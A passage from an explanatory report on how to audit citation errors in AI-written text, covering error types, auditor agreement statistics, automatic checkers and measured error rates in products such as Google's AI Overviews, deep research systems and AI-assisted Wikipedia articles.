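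| D: port accounts | In 1974, the port authority bought an automatic timer for the Tessel Point lighthouse. |
| E: bookshop | In his memoir, the goalkeeper Ivo Marsh looks back on 300 matches. |
| F: weather archive | The page doesn't open, and the Wayback Machine has no copy. |
| G: museum report | In our 2019 questionnaire, 62% of visitors wanted the lamp relit. |
| H: council minutes | The council paid for repairs to the lamp in 2021. |

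1. **The height: supported.** Page A doesn't contain the figure of six metres, but 30 minus 24 is six, and both heights describe the same structure. The word "because" deserved a check, and the word "so" on the page confirms the connection.
2. **The lamp: inaccurate paraphrasing.** March 1936 is on the page, but as the date when engineers installed the lamp. Keepers lit it 14 months later.
3. **The timer: improper inferential linking.** The pages support both Marsh's departure and the purchase of the timer. The word "replaced" adds that the timer took over his job. Neither page connects the two events. Marsh may simply have retired, and the timer may have controlled the foghorn.
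4. **The memoir: citing an irrelevant source.** Page E is about a goalkeeper with the same name. A search for "Ivo Marsh keeper" could easily return it. The lighthouse keeper may also have written a memoir, so the auditor doesn't record the claim as false.
5. **The storm: could not be checked.** The sentence is neither supported nor unsupported until someone finds the page.
6. **The questionnaire: two errors.** The museum asked visitors, not residents, so the first half is an inaccurate paraphrase. Page H gives no reason for the council's decision, so "persuaded" is an improper link. Changing "residents" to "visitors" would correct only the first error.

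The auditor could check five of the six sentences. The pages support one, and the other four contain five errors: two inaccurate paraphrases, two improper links and one irrelevant source. The percentage of sentences with errors will therefore differ from the percentage of errors of each type, and the auditor should choose which to use before starting.

### Working with a second auditor

Two careful people could disagree about the timer, because one might think that an automatic timer at a lighthouse obviously does a keeper's work. The usual way to measure how often this happens is to have two people judge the same sentences without seeing each other's verdicts.

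Auditors should practise first. Rashkin and colleagues ran a trial of 50 to 100 items in which annotators wrote a reason for every verdict, then revised the guide where the reasons showed misunderstandings. Annotators took about six minutes on average to judge an answer in a conversation during the trial, and about two minutes once they no longer had to give reasons. The annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* also completed practice tasks before the main work.

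If there isn't time for two people to judge everything, having both judge a random sample is enough to estimate agreement. Liu and colleagues had one person judge most answers but collected three sets of judgments for 250 of them.

The simplest measure is the share of sentences on which the two auditors agree, but this is misleading when most sentences have support. Suppose two auditors judge 100 sentences:

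| | Second auditor: supported | Second auditor: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor: supported | 80 | 5 |
| First auditor: unsupported | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 90 sentences, or 90%. But each auditor calls 85% of sentences supported, so they would often agree even if they chose their verdicts at random in those proportions. The expected agreement by chance is:

> 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

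Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the auditors achieved:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

If the second auditor had called every sentence supported, the two would still have agreed on 85% of sentences, but kappa would be 0. Researchers often call kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but this is only a convention.

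In the example, both auditors rejected just ten sentences. A kappa for error type would use those ten sentences, which are too few to show whether the auditors can reliably tell the types apart. Any agreement score also depends on which sentences are sampled. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators scored 0.80 on 60 sentences, using a measure related to kappa that works for any number of annotators. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the sample, ran from 0.66 to 0.92.

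High agreement also doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because auditors who are lenient in the same way will miss the same errors. When Rashkin and colleagues' annotators judged answers in conversations, they agreed more closely with one another (0.76) than with two of the researchers acting as experts (0.54). The experts were generally stricter when wording was vague. A third reader can use the copied passages and written reasons to check whether each verdict follows from the source.

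### How precise is the result?

Suppose the auditors settle their disagreements and find that 15 of 100 randomly chosen sentences are unsupported. Another 100 sentences from the same articles would probably give a slightly different number. A standard way to calculate the 95% interval is Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed share, n is the number of sentences, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

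> interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 15 failures in 100 sentences, the confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%. An audit of this size can show that errors are neither rare nor in the majority, but it can't distinguish a true error rate of 12% from one of 18%. Halving the interval takes about four times as many sentences. With 60 failures in 400, it runs from 12% to 19%.

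The rates for individual error types are even less certain. If the 15 failures consist of eight improper links, five inaccurate paraphrases and two irrelevant sources, the intervals are:

| Error type | Found in 100 sentences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Improper inferential linking | 8 | 4–15% |
| Inaccurate paraphrasing | 5 | 2–11% |
| Citing an irrelevant source | 2 | 1–7% |

The overlap between the intervals is large, so the order of the three types could easily change in another sample.

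Sampling flagged and passed sentences separately doesn't remove this problem. In the earlier example, the auditor found three unsupported sentences among 50 that the software had passed, which gives an interval of 2% to 16%. Passed sentences are 85% of the total, so they could contribute from 2 to 14 percentage points to the overall rate. The auditor would estimate that rate better by spending about three quarters of the reading time on passed sentences. Flagged sentences are more useful for collecting examples of each error type.

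These intervals also assume that each sentence is an independent draw. Sentences from one article share a topic and many of the same sources, so their errors tend to occur together. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

> effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

m is the number of sentences from each article, and r measures how alike the verdicts within an article are, from 0 (no more alike than verdicts from different articles) to 1 (identical). With ten sentences from each of ten articles and an r of 0.05, the 100 sentences give about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval for a 15% failure rate widens to between 8% and 25%. Reading one sentence from each of 100 articles avoids this loss of precision, but the auditor then has to learn 100 subjects instead of ten.

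## How well can software detect and classify the errors?

Checking thousands of sentences by hand is too slow, so most large studies use software to judge the citations. Programs are better at detecting a faulty citation than at identifying what is wrong with it, and two programs can report very different error rates for the same text.

### Entailment models and language model judges

Entailment models score from 0 to 1 how likely it is that a sentence follows from a source, and a cut-off turns the score into a verdict. Gao and colleagues' formulas use these verdicts. A judge is a general language model that receives the same texts with written instructions and returns a label, often with a reason. It can apply a detailed definition of support, but its verdict depends on the definition's wording.

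The table lists three faulty sentences from the invented lighthouse article, with the verdicts that seem likely given how the checkers work. These verdicts are predictions, not test results.

| Error | Sentence | Entailment model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate paraphrasing | Keepers first lit the electric lamp in March 1936. | Probably flags it, because the page dates the lighting to May 1937 | Flags it if the instructions require every date to match |
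| Improper inferential linking | In 1974, the port authority replaced the last resident keeper, Ivo Marsh, with an automatic timer. | May pass it, because the names, the year and the timer are all in the two pages | Flags it if the instructions forbid filling gaps between sources |
| Citing an irrelevant source | Marsh later published a memoir. | Probably passes it, because the page mentions a memoir by Ivo Marsh | Flags it if the judge also sees that the article is about a lighthouse keeper, not a goalkeeper |

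A program, like a human auditor, needs the full meaning of a sentence before checking it, as the memoir sentence shows. If "Marsh" were replaced with "the Tessel Point lighthouse keeper Ivo Marsh", the entailment model would probably flag the sentence too. Citation errors are much easier to detect when the cited page shares no name with the sentence.

Weak language models can judge a sentence to be supported just because the source is on the same topic. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* that Qwen-2.5-7B, without special training, labelled 87% of a set of scientific claims as supported. One claim was that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before the age of six months. The cited abstract was about such deaths but contained neither number.

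### Strict and lenient checkers

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had already labelled.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations | 90% | 54% |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a research system | 50% | 92% |
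| GPT-4o as a judge | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

The entailment model caught almost all the errors, but it also rejected three quarters of the supported claims. Much of the difference between checkers comes from where each sets its cut-off for flagging a claim. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three checkers to catch the same share of unsupported claims, people had about the same amount of text to review with each.

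The same five checkers flagged about 3% to 18% of the citations written by research agents, depending on how strict the checker was. Even the strictest rejected a far smaller share of these citations than of the labelled claims, so a checker's error rate on one collection can't simply be used to correct its results on another. The checkers also disagreed about which citations to flag. Among three of them, agreement on flagged citations was only 0.27 to 0.30, where 1 means that they flagged the same ones.

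*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports a similar gap for Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit posts. A small fact-checking model called MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported, and a language model judge flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7% of claims, less than a third of those MiniCheck flagged. But both found the highest rate in answers about finance. Comparing groups of articles with the same checker may therefore be safer than relying on the rates themselves.

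### The judge's question decides the result

Zhu and colleagues used three prompts to reward their model for good citations. A citation passes one of them, the precision prompt, if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. The lamp sentence's citation passes because the page confirms that the lighthouse had an electric lamp, that keepers lit it, and that something happened to it in March 1936.

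The recall prompt is only slightly stricter. It gives 1 point if the source supports "most information" in the statement, and 0.5 if it supports more than half but a small part is missing or contradicted. The lamp sentence could fit either description. If it scores 0.5 for recall and 1 for precision, its F1 is 0.67, so a citation with the wrong date could earn two thirds of the credit. A third prompt checks whether an uncited sentence needs a citation.

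The precision prompt is reasonable if it is only meant to find irrelevant sources. But its result is not comparable with Gao and colleagues' citation precision, which is 0 for every citation in an unsupported sentence. The ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark, on which the Scholar QA system had such high precision, is also less strict than Gao and colleagues' formula. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* explains that the benchmark counts citations that support a claim fully or partially.

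The prompt in *CompareDR* is much stricter. It tells the judge to preserve all conditions, dates, denominators and qualifications, and to count support for only one component of a claim as partial. The lamp sentence should fail under these instructions.

Asking about relevance and support separately can distinguish irrelevant sources from the other two errors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight judges and 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. One claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite. The textbook is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

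The two questions overlapped, however, because the relevance prompt also asked whether the page provides "supporting information for the claims". When six models labelled the pairs for the benchmark, their labels differed on relevance in 263 cases and on support in 115. The differences on relevance most often involved pages that covered the right subject but had the wrong fact.

### Splitting by sentence or by claim

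Gao and colleagues' formula scores each sentence as a whole. *ALiiCE* (2024) introduced a method for sentences with citations in more than one place, such as "Cups can be made of glass (A) or plastic (B, C)". A program analyses the sentence's grammar and, for each citation, removes the words that belong only to the other citations. This leaves "Cups can be made of glass" to check against A, and "Cups can be made of plastic" to check against B and C. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters does the checking.

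The table compares the two methods on answers with citations inside sentences. The questions come from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

| Model that wrote the answers | Recall by sentence | Recall by claim | Precision by sentence | Precision by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 69.3% | 66.1% | 75.7% |

Recall probably falls because a passage cited elsewhere in the sentence no longer counts as support for a claim. Precision rises because scoring by claim reduces the formula's penalty for passages that support only part of a sentence.

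Splitting also keeps the source text short. Several passages joined together can exceed an entailment model's input limit, which may cut off some of the evidence. The grammar program split some claims incorrectly, but correcting them changed the verdict for only five of 1,935 claims on ASQA. Agreement with human annotators was good, with a kappa of 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for precision.

A program that splits sentences into smaller claims can lose the connection between two facts. If it turns the sentence about the timer into "Marsh left in 1974" and "the port authority bought a timer in 1974", both claims pass, even if the source doesn't support the connection between them.

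### Quotation errors in scientific papers

Researchers who study scientific publishing use the term "quotation error" for a reference that doesn't support the statement citing it, even if the statement quotes nothing. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, collected 250 statements from journal articles, each paired with a reference it cites. The references fully supported 124 statements, partially supported 14 and did not support 112. About two thirds of the pairs came from earlier studies of citation accuracy, and most of the rest from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers.

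GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o labelled the pairs using different amounts of the cited article. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy.

| Text provided | Unsupported statements | Fully supported statements | All statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 89% | 36% | 59% |
| Title and abstract | 89% | 40% | 62% |
| Title, abstract and three excerpts | 84% | 63% | 70% |
| Title and PDF, searched by OpenAI's own tool | 85% | 56% | 68% |

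GPT-4 Turbo rejected most bad references from the title alone, probably because some were obviously irrelevant. For example, one statement about high-school translation classes cited a paper on protein structure. Text beyond the title mainly helped the model recognise good references.

The other models did not improve as steadily with more source text. Given the title and abstract, GPT-4o was right 49.6% of the time, the same score it would have got by labelling every statement fully supported. It mislabelled most of the fully supported statements as partially supported. When Zhang and Abernethy merged these two labels, more source text generally improved the results.

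Many of the false alarms came from reading a citation too literally. One statement mentioned metal catalysts "such as copper" and cited a paper on palladium, another metal catalyst. GPT-4 Turbo gave the citation a lower rating because the paper didn't mention copper, but the human label was full support.

Huang and colleagues used 1,182 pairs from the SciFact dataset, each consisting of a short scientific claim and the abstract of a cited paper. They also used 222 complete citation sentences from the NealSmith dataset, which come from leading science journals. The models had to decide whether the source supported the statement, contradicted it or gave too little information. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

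| Checker | SciFact, abstract | NealSmith, abstract | NealSmith, abstract and text from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT, a small older model trained on the task | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| Best large model with a prompt only | 85% | 37% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B trained on the task | 87% | 47% | 51% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that training a language model improves detection. Training clearly beat prompting, but the much smaller SciBERT did slightly better still on the journal sentences. The main result is the gap between the datasets, as good scores on short, isolated claims evidently don't carry over to the longer sentences that authors really write. On NealSmith, no model had an F1 above 29% for the "contradicted" label, which there includes every statement that the source supports only partially or not at all.

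More text didn't always help here either. Ten sentences from the paper, chosen for their similarity to its abstract, raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on NealSmith but lowered another trained model's. Qwen-Plus, the only model tested on whole papers, scored higher with ten sentences (38%) than with the full text (35%).

The researchers also read the trained models' mistakes and sorted them into four kinds.

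| Kind of mistake | Claim | Human label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge that annotators assumed | 1,000 people in the UK carry the infection vCJD without symptoms. | Contradicted | Too little information |
| Units | People with vitamin D levels above 75 nmol/litre don't need a high calcium intake to prevent a certain gland disorder. | Too little information | Supported |
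| Increments against totals | Nigerians are the largest group of doctors in the US who trained in sub-Saharan Africa. | Too little information | Supported |
| Skipped conditions | Adding four named substances during the reprogramming of cells produces heart progenitor cells. | Supported | Too little information |

The source for the first claim gives only an infection rate, and annotators had to know the UK's population to turn it into a number of people. This mistake does little harm in an audit, because both labels mean the source doesn't support the claim. Skipping the four substances causes a false alarm. The other two mistakes are more serious because they let an unsupported claim pass. The source on doctors reports that the number of Nigerians had grown the most, which doesn't make them the largest group. Huang and colleagues don't report how often each kind of mistake occurred.

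### Agreement on partial support

Current language models can agree closely with people on partial support when the evidence is short. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 70 pairs of a medical claim and a quotation, then compared their labels with those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Kappa between the model and each annotator was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as between the two annotators (0.85). Both annotators agreed with the model on all 30 pairs it had labeled fully supported. Of the 30 it had labeled partially supported, one annotator agreed on 26 and the other on 25, and they labeled the rest fully supported.

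Agreement was weaker in law. In *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model checked each claim in a legal answer against the passage it cited, and two annotators with legal training judged 148 of the claims. The model did well at flagging claims without enough support. It caught 88% of them, and 80% of its flags were correct. But its four labels (supported, partially supported, unsupported and miscited) matched the annotators' labels only weakly, so Qian and colleagues treat them as advisory.

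*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* compared a model judge with researchers on claims in long research reports. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation at least partially supports its claim, and 69% of the time on whether it fully does. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that an annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly. Since judges can be either too strict or too lenient, each combination of model and prompt needs its own comparison with people.

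### Naming the type of error

*How Are Citations Wrong?* tests most directly whether current models can classify citation errors. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared 1,453 citation sentences with passages from the cited papers. They chose between "correct" and nine types of error. The table shows the lowest and highest F1 scores when the models reasoned before answering.

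| Category | Number of examples | Closest of the three types | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 431 | Citing an irrelevant source | 92–99% |
| Wrong number | 85 | Inaccurate paraphrasing | 73–87% |
| Opposite claim | 92 | Inaccurate paraphrasing | 62–75% |
| Wrong entity | 116 | Inaccurate paraphrasing | 39–55% |
| Over-generalization | 74 | Improper inferential linking | 28–53% |
| Partial evidence | 25 | Any of the three | 19–43% |

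As one would expect, missing evidence was the easiest error to classify and over-generalization was among the hardest. Reasoning helped most with the difficult categories. For example, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's F1 for over-generalization from 3% to 39%. The test covers only part of improper linking, because it has no category for an unwarranted connection between two sources.

The study also reports scores of 92% to 97% for separating correct from incorrect citations, but these figures don't fit its detailed results. Each is an average of two F1 scores, one for correct and one for incorrect citations. In the detailed results, the F1 score for correct citations was only 78% to 86%, so the average could not exceed 93% even with a perfect score for incorrect citations. The models are still much better at detecting errors than at classifying them, but the gap is probably smaller than reported.

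Some mistakes were about how strictly to judge a sentence, not how to understand it. According to one sentence, a dataset had 300 more annotations than an earlier one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly calculated the difference as 278, then accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Many readers would agree, and the instructions didn't specify how much rounding to allow.

### When to rely on automatic checking

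The main argument for software is that it can read everything. It need not be expensive, since the software judges in Leung and colleagues' test varied 49-fold in price, and price didn't predict accuracy. The researchers had inserted 19 kinds of error, including wrong dates, irrelevant pages, reversed causes and overgeneralizations. On average, the judges rejected about 86% of even the subtlest errors, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of supported claims.

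False alarms matter more when most sentences are supported. If 100 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, a judge that catches 86% of them but wrongly flags 18% of the others will flag 86 unsupported sentences and 162 supported ones. Only about 35% of its flags will be right, and it will report an error rate of 24.8% when the true rate is 10%. It still works well for finding errors, because an auditor who reads only the 248 flagged sentences will see 86 of the 100 unsupported ones.

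Goo and colleagues show how to choose a cut-off that catches a desired share of errors. An auditor collects citations that people have found to be unsupported, runs the checker on them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With n such citations and a tolerance of α for missed errors, the cut-off is the score in position k:

> k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 collected unsupported citations and a tolerance of 10%, k is 90. Flagging every citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest score in that collection will catch a new unsupported citation with a probability of at least 90%. The method doesn't limit false alarms, and it works only if the new errors resemble the collected ones. A cut-off set using citations to irrelevant pages would miss more than 10% of improper links if those links score higher, which seems likely because their sources are on the right subject.

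Relying on software is hardest to justify for errors of inference. The high detection rates come from tests on errors that researchers inserted, and Bai and colleagues' work on summaries suggests that real errors are harder to recognise. A judge that compares one sentence with one page also can't detect smoothing. None of these tests measures how often a judge passes a sentence that joins two accurate, correctly cited facts with an unwarranted "therefore".

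## How common are these errors in current systems?

In recent studies, the share of unsupported claims or citations ranges from about one in ten to more than half. Most of these studies don't distinguish improper inferential linking from inaccurate paraphrasing or irrelevant sources. They also count different things, from single claims to whole articles, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

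### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are short answers with citations that Google shows above its ordinary search results. A version of the Gemini model writes them from retrieved pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent Google 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with every page that its overview cited and the researchers could read. It gave one of five labels to each of 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

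| Label | Share of claims | Example | Closest error type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: a page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | None |
| Vague: the pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. A page gives that time for 2025. | Sometimes inaccurate paraphrasing or improper linking |
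| Ambiguous: the pages disagree | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024. One page gives 2023. | None, because one page supports the claim |
| Incorrect: a page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. A page describes a flyby. | Inaccurate paraphrasing |
| Omitted: no page supports the claim | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival. | Any of the three, or an added fact |

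Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery count the first two labels as supported and the other three, which cover 11.0% of claims, as unsupported. A stricter auditor would reject some of the vague claims, including the one about the Oscars, whose stated time comes from a different year's ceremony. The study also misses many irrelevant citations, because a claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it.

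Two annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and their final labels matched the model's in 98 cases. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted", so false alarms seem to be rare. In the two cases where they disagreed, the model's verdict was too lenient. If both of those claims were unsupported, and so were one in 20 of all the claims the model passed, the true rate would be about 15%, but a sample of 40 passed claims is too small to confirm this.

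The researchers did not collect pages from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, so they may have missed support for some of the claims they counted as unsupported. If those sites supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because it counts a claim as supported even when another cited page contradicts it. If the sites supported only the omitted claims and not the incorrect ones, the rate would be about 6.7%.

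Pages can also change after an overview is written but before researchers check its claims. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because many of those searches were for weather forecasts, and the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them.

An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so errors are much more common per overview than per claim. At least one claim lacked support in 58% of the overviews.

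### Medical questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found far more unsupported text in the same product. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and 96.4% returned an overview. The overviews contained 24,060 statements:

| Kind of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
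| Cited, and a cited page supports it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited, but no cited page supports it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Cited, but an unreadable page leaves the verdict open | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

The support rate was 47.1%, calculated from only the 12,175 statements in the first two rows. HallOumi, a small model trained to verify claims, made these judgments. On a sample of 100 statements, it classified 54% as supported, while human coders classified 67% as supported. After correcting for this difference, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the checkable statements had support, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%. This implies that about 43% were unsupported, or 31% if the true support rate was at the top of the interval.

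In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. This advice is an added fact, or possibly a conclusion from something else on the pages.

Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were harder and that they used a different checker, which may help explain the gap between 11% and 43%. Difficulty probably explains little of the gap, because support fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. The medical subject doesn't seem to explain it either, because health had the highest support rate of any category in the study of trending searches, at 94.8%, although that category had only 74 overviews.

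The method of checking probably matters more. HallOumi compared each statement with the pages cited for it, whereas Grok could use any readable page cited in the overview. If a fact is on one page but the overview cites another page for it, the statement fails HallOumi's check and the claim passes Grok's. A statement can also contain several claims, which gives it more ways to fail.

Unsupported statements were not necessarily false. Agnoli and colleagues also had a model grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was almost unrelated to the share of its statements that were supported (a correlation of 0.01). One explanation they suggest is that Gemini answers from what it learned in training and finds matching citations afterwards, but they can't test this with their data.

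SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. The comparable figure for AI Overviews on trending searches is 58%. For GPT-4o with web search, Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

### Deep research systems

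In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. A program paired each sentence with each page it cited and applied three tests. The first checked whether the link worked. In the second, a judge model checked whether the page covered the sentence's topic, and in the third, whether the page supported the sentence's facts. A pair failed the third test if a fact was contradicted, absent or uncertain. The table shows some of the results, and its last column is the second result minus the third.

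| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts | Relevant but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 19 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 34 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 49 points |

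The study separates irrelevant sources from other errors. Across the 11 commercial models, 4% to 19% of citations led to a page on another topic. Every model more often cited a relevant page that didn't support the sentence. This second group includes inaccurate paraphrasing, improper linking and added facts, which the study doesn't distinguish. Irrelevant sources were also the smallest of the three groups in Shao and colleagues' audit of STORM.

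The support scores are probably too low, for two reasons. When a sentence cites two pages that each support half of it, the sentence can fail the check against each page even though the pages together support all of it. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may belong only to the last sentence. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reading 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

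The sample of reports may also be smaller than it seems. The researchers drew on 130 questions, but the published success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 questions per model. The models are older than those in the 2026 smoothing study, where about a quarter of the main conclusions needed a material correction even in the best systems.

In a second experiment, the researchers limited how many times Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could use their search tools. With a limit of two uses, about 80% of each model's citations supported their sentences. With a limit of 150, 58% of Claude Opus 4.6's citations did, and 17% of GPT-5.4's. The relevance of the citations stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models confuse facts when they have to combine too much material.

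The size of this effect is uncertain. Claude's percentages could come from fewer than 50 citations at each limit. Results also vary a good deal between runs. GPT-5.4 scored 48% in the main test, where the commercial models used their tools 73 to 211 times, but 17% to 37% in this experiment with limits of 70 or more.

Two studies measured citation accuracy, the share of citations in which the cited page supports the text. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 expert-written research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 303 questions, more than half about matters of public debate, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. The two studies have three companies' deep research products in common.

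| Product | *DeepResearch Bench* | *DeepTRACE* |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% |
| Google Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% |

Perplexity is well ahead of OpenAI in one study and well behind it in the other, but the products changed between the two tests, and the questions and judges also differed. Neither study gives a secure ranking. The default judge in *DeepTRACE* was GPT-5, and OpenAI's product, also based on GPT-5, came first. GPT-5's verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62) on 100 checks. Du and colleagues compared their report-quality scores with human ratings, but not their citation scores. *DeepTRACE* also gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text.

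Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report the share of relevant statements that none of a system's listed sources support, from 12.5% for OpenAI's product to 97.5% for Perplexity's. These figures are harder to use because Perplexity's is difficult to reconcile with its other results. Its answers had about six citations each, and 58% of the citations were accurate. For both results to be right, the accurate citations would have to be mostly on statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

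A long report can contain many citation errors even when its accuracy score is good. Gemini's reports in *DeepResearch Bench* had an average of 111 supported citations and an accuracy of 81.4%, which implies about 25 unsupported citations per report. Reports by xAI's Grok had a similar accuracy of 83.6%, but averaged eight supported citations and about two unsupported ones.

*DRACO* (2026), a more recent benchmark, scores citation quality mainly by whether a report cites primary documents, such as a company's official filings. A report could earn those points and still misstate what the documents contain. The benchmark covers 100 tasks from real user requests, with an average of 39 criteria per task, about five of which concern citations. Perplexity produced the benchmark, and its own product came first in every category.

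### Chatbot text in Wikipedia articles

Wiki Education, which trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes a review of the 3,078 new articles that its participants had created since 2022. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 178 of them (5.8%), none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reading the 178 articles and checking their sources.

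Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references, the problem the staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning a sentence cited a real and apparently relevant source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. The staff moved recent articles back to drafts, cut others down to a few lines and proposed some for deletion.

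These results closely match the problem of real pages that don't support the text, but they don't show which of the three errors was responsible. A source can be "relevant-sounding" and lack the information because the model added a fact, drew a conclusion or never read the page. Wiki Education doesn't report whether the chatbots had searched the web, so some of the articles may not have been grounded. A model that writes from what it learned in training and then names plausible sources would produce the same pattern.

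The review also had no comparison group, since the staff did not check the other 2,900 articles in the same way. In an online discussion that ColinWright started (2026), one reader objected that failed verification has always been common on Wikipedia and asked what the normal rate was. The objection is strong against the two-thirds figure, because even a low failure rate per sentence could produce a similar result. If only 5% of cited sentences failed, independently of one another, an article with 20 cited sentences would have a 64% chance of containing at least one failure. Wiki Education doesn't state how many failures an article needed to be counted in the two-thirds.

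The objection is weaker against the finding that, in most flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. The WikiCrow evaluation found such failures in only about a quarter of statements in ordinary Wikipedia articles.

A separate problem is that the detector finds text pasted unchanged from a chatbot more easily than text someone has rewritten. People who paste an answer unchanged are probably also less likely to have checked the sources. If so, the 178 articles contain the worst of the AI text, and the failure rate for all AI-assisted articles would be lower.

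How serious this is depends on how much AI text Pangram misses, and the evidence on that conflicts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that over 96% of AI-labelled rewrites went undetected by Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, after "humanization", which disguises AI text as human writing. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Pangram almost never missed AI text or flagged human text, even when the AI text had been humanized. False alarms seem to be the smaller problem on Wikipedia, since Pangram classified all the student edits from 2015 until ChatGPT's launch as human. Having reviewers check a random sample of the unflagged articles, without knowing which ones Pangram flagged, would address both objections.

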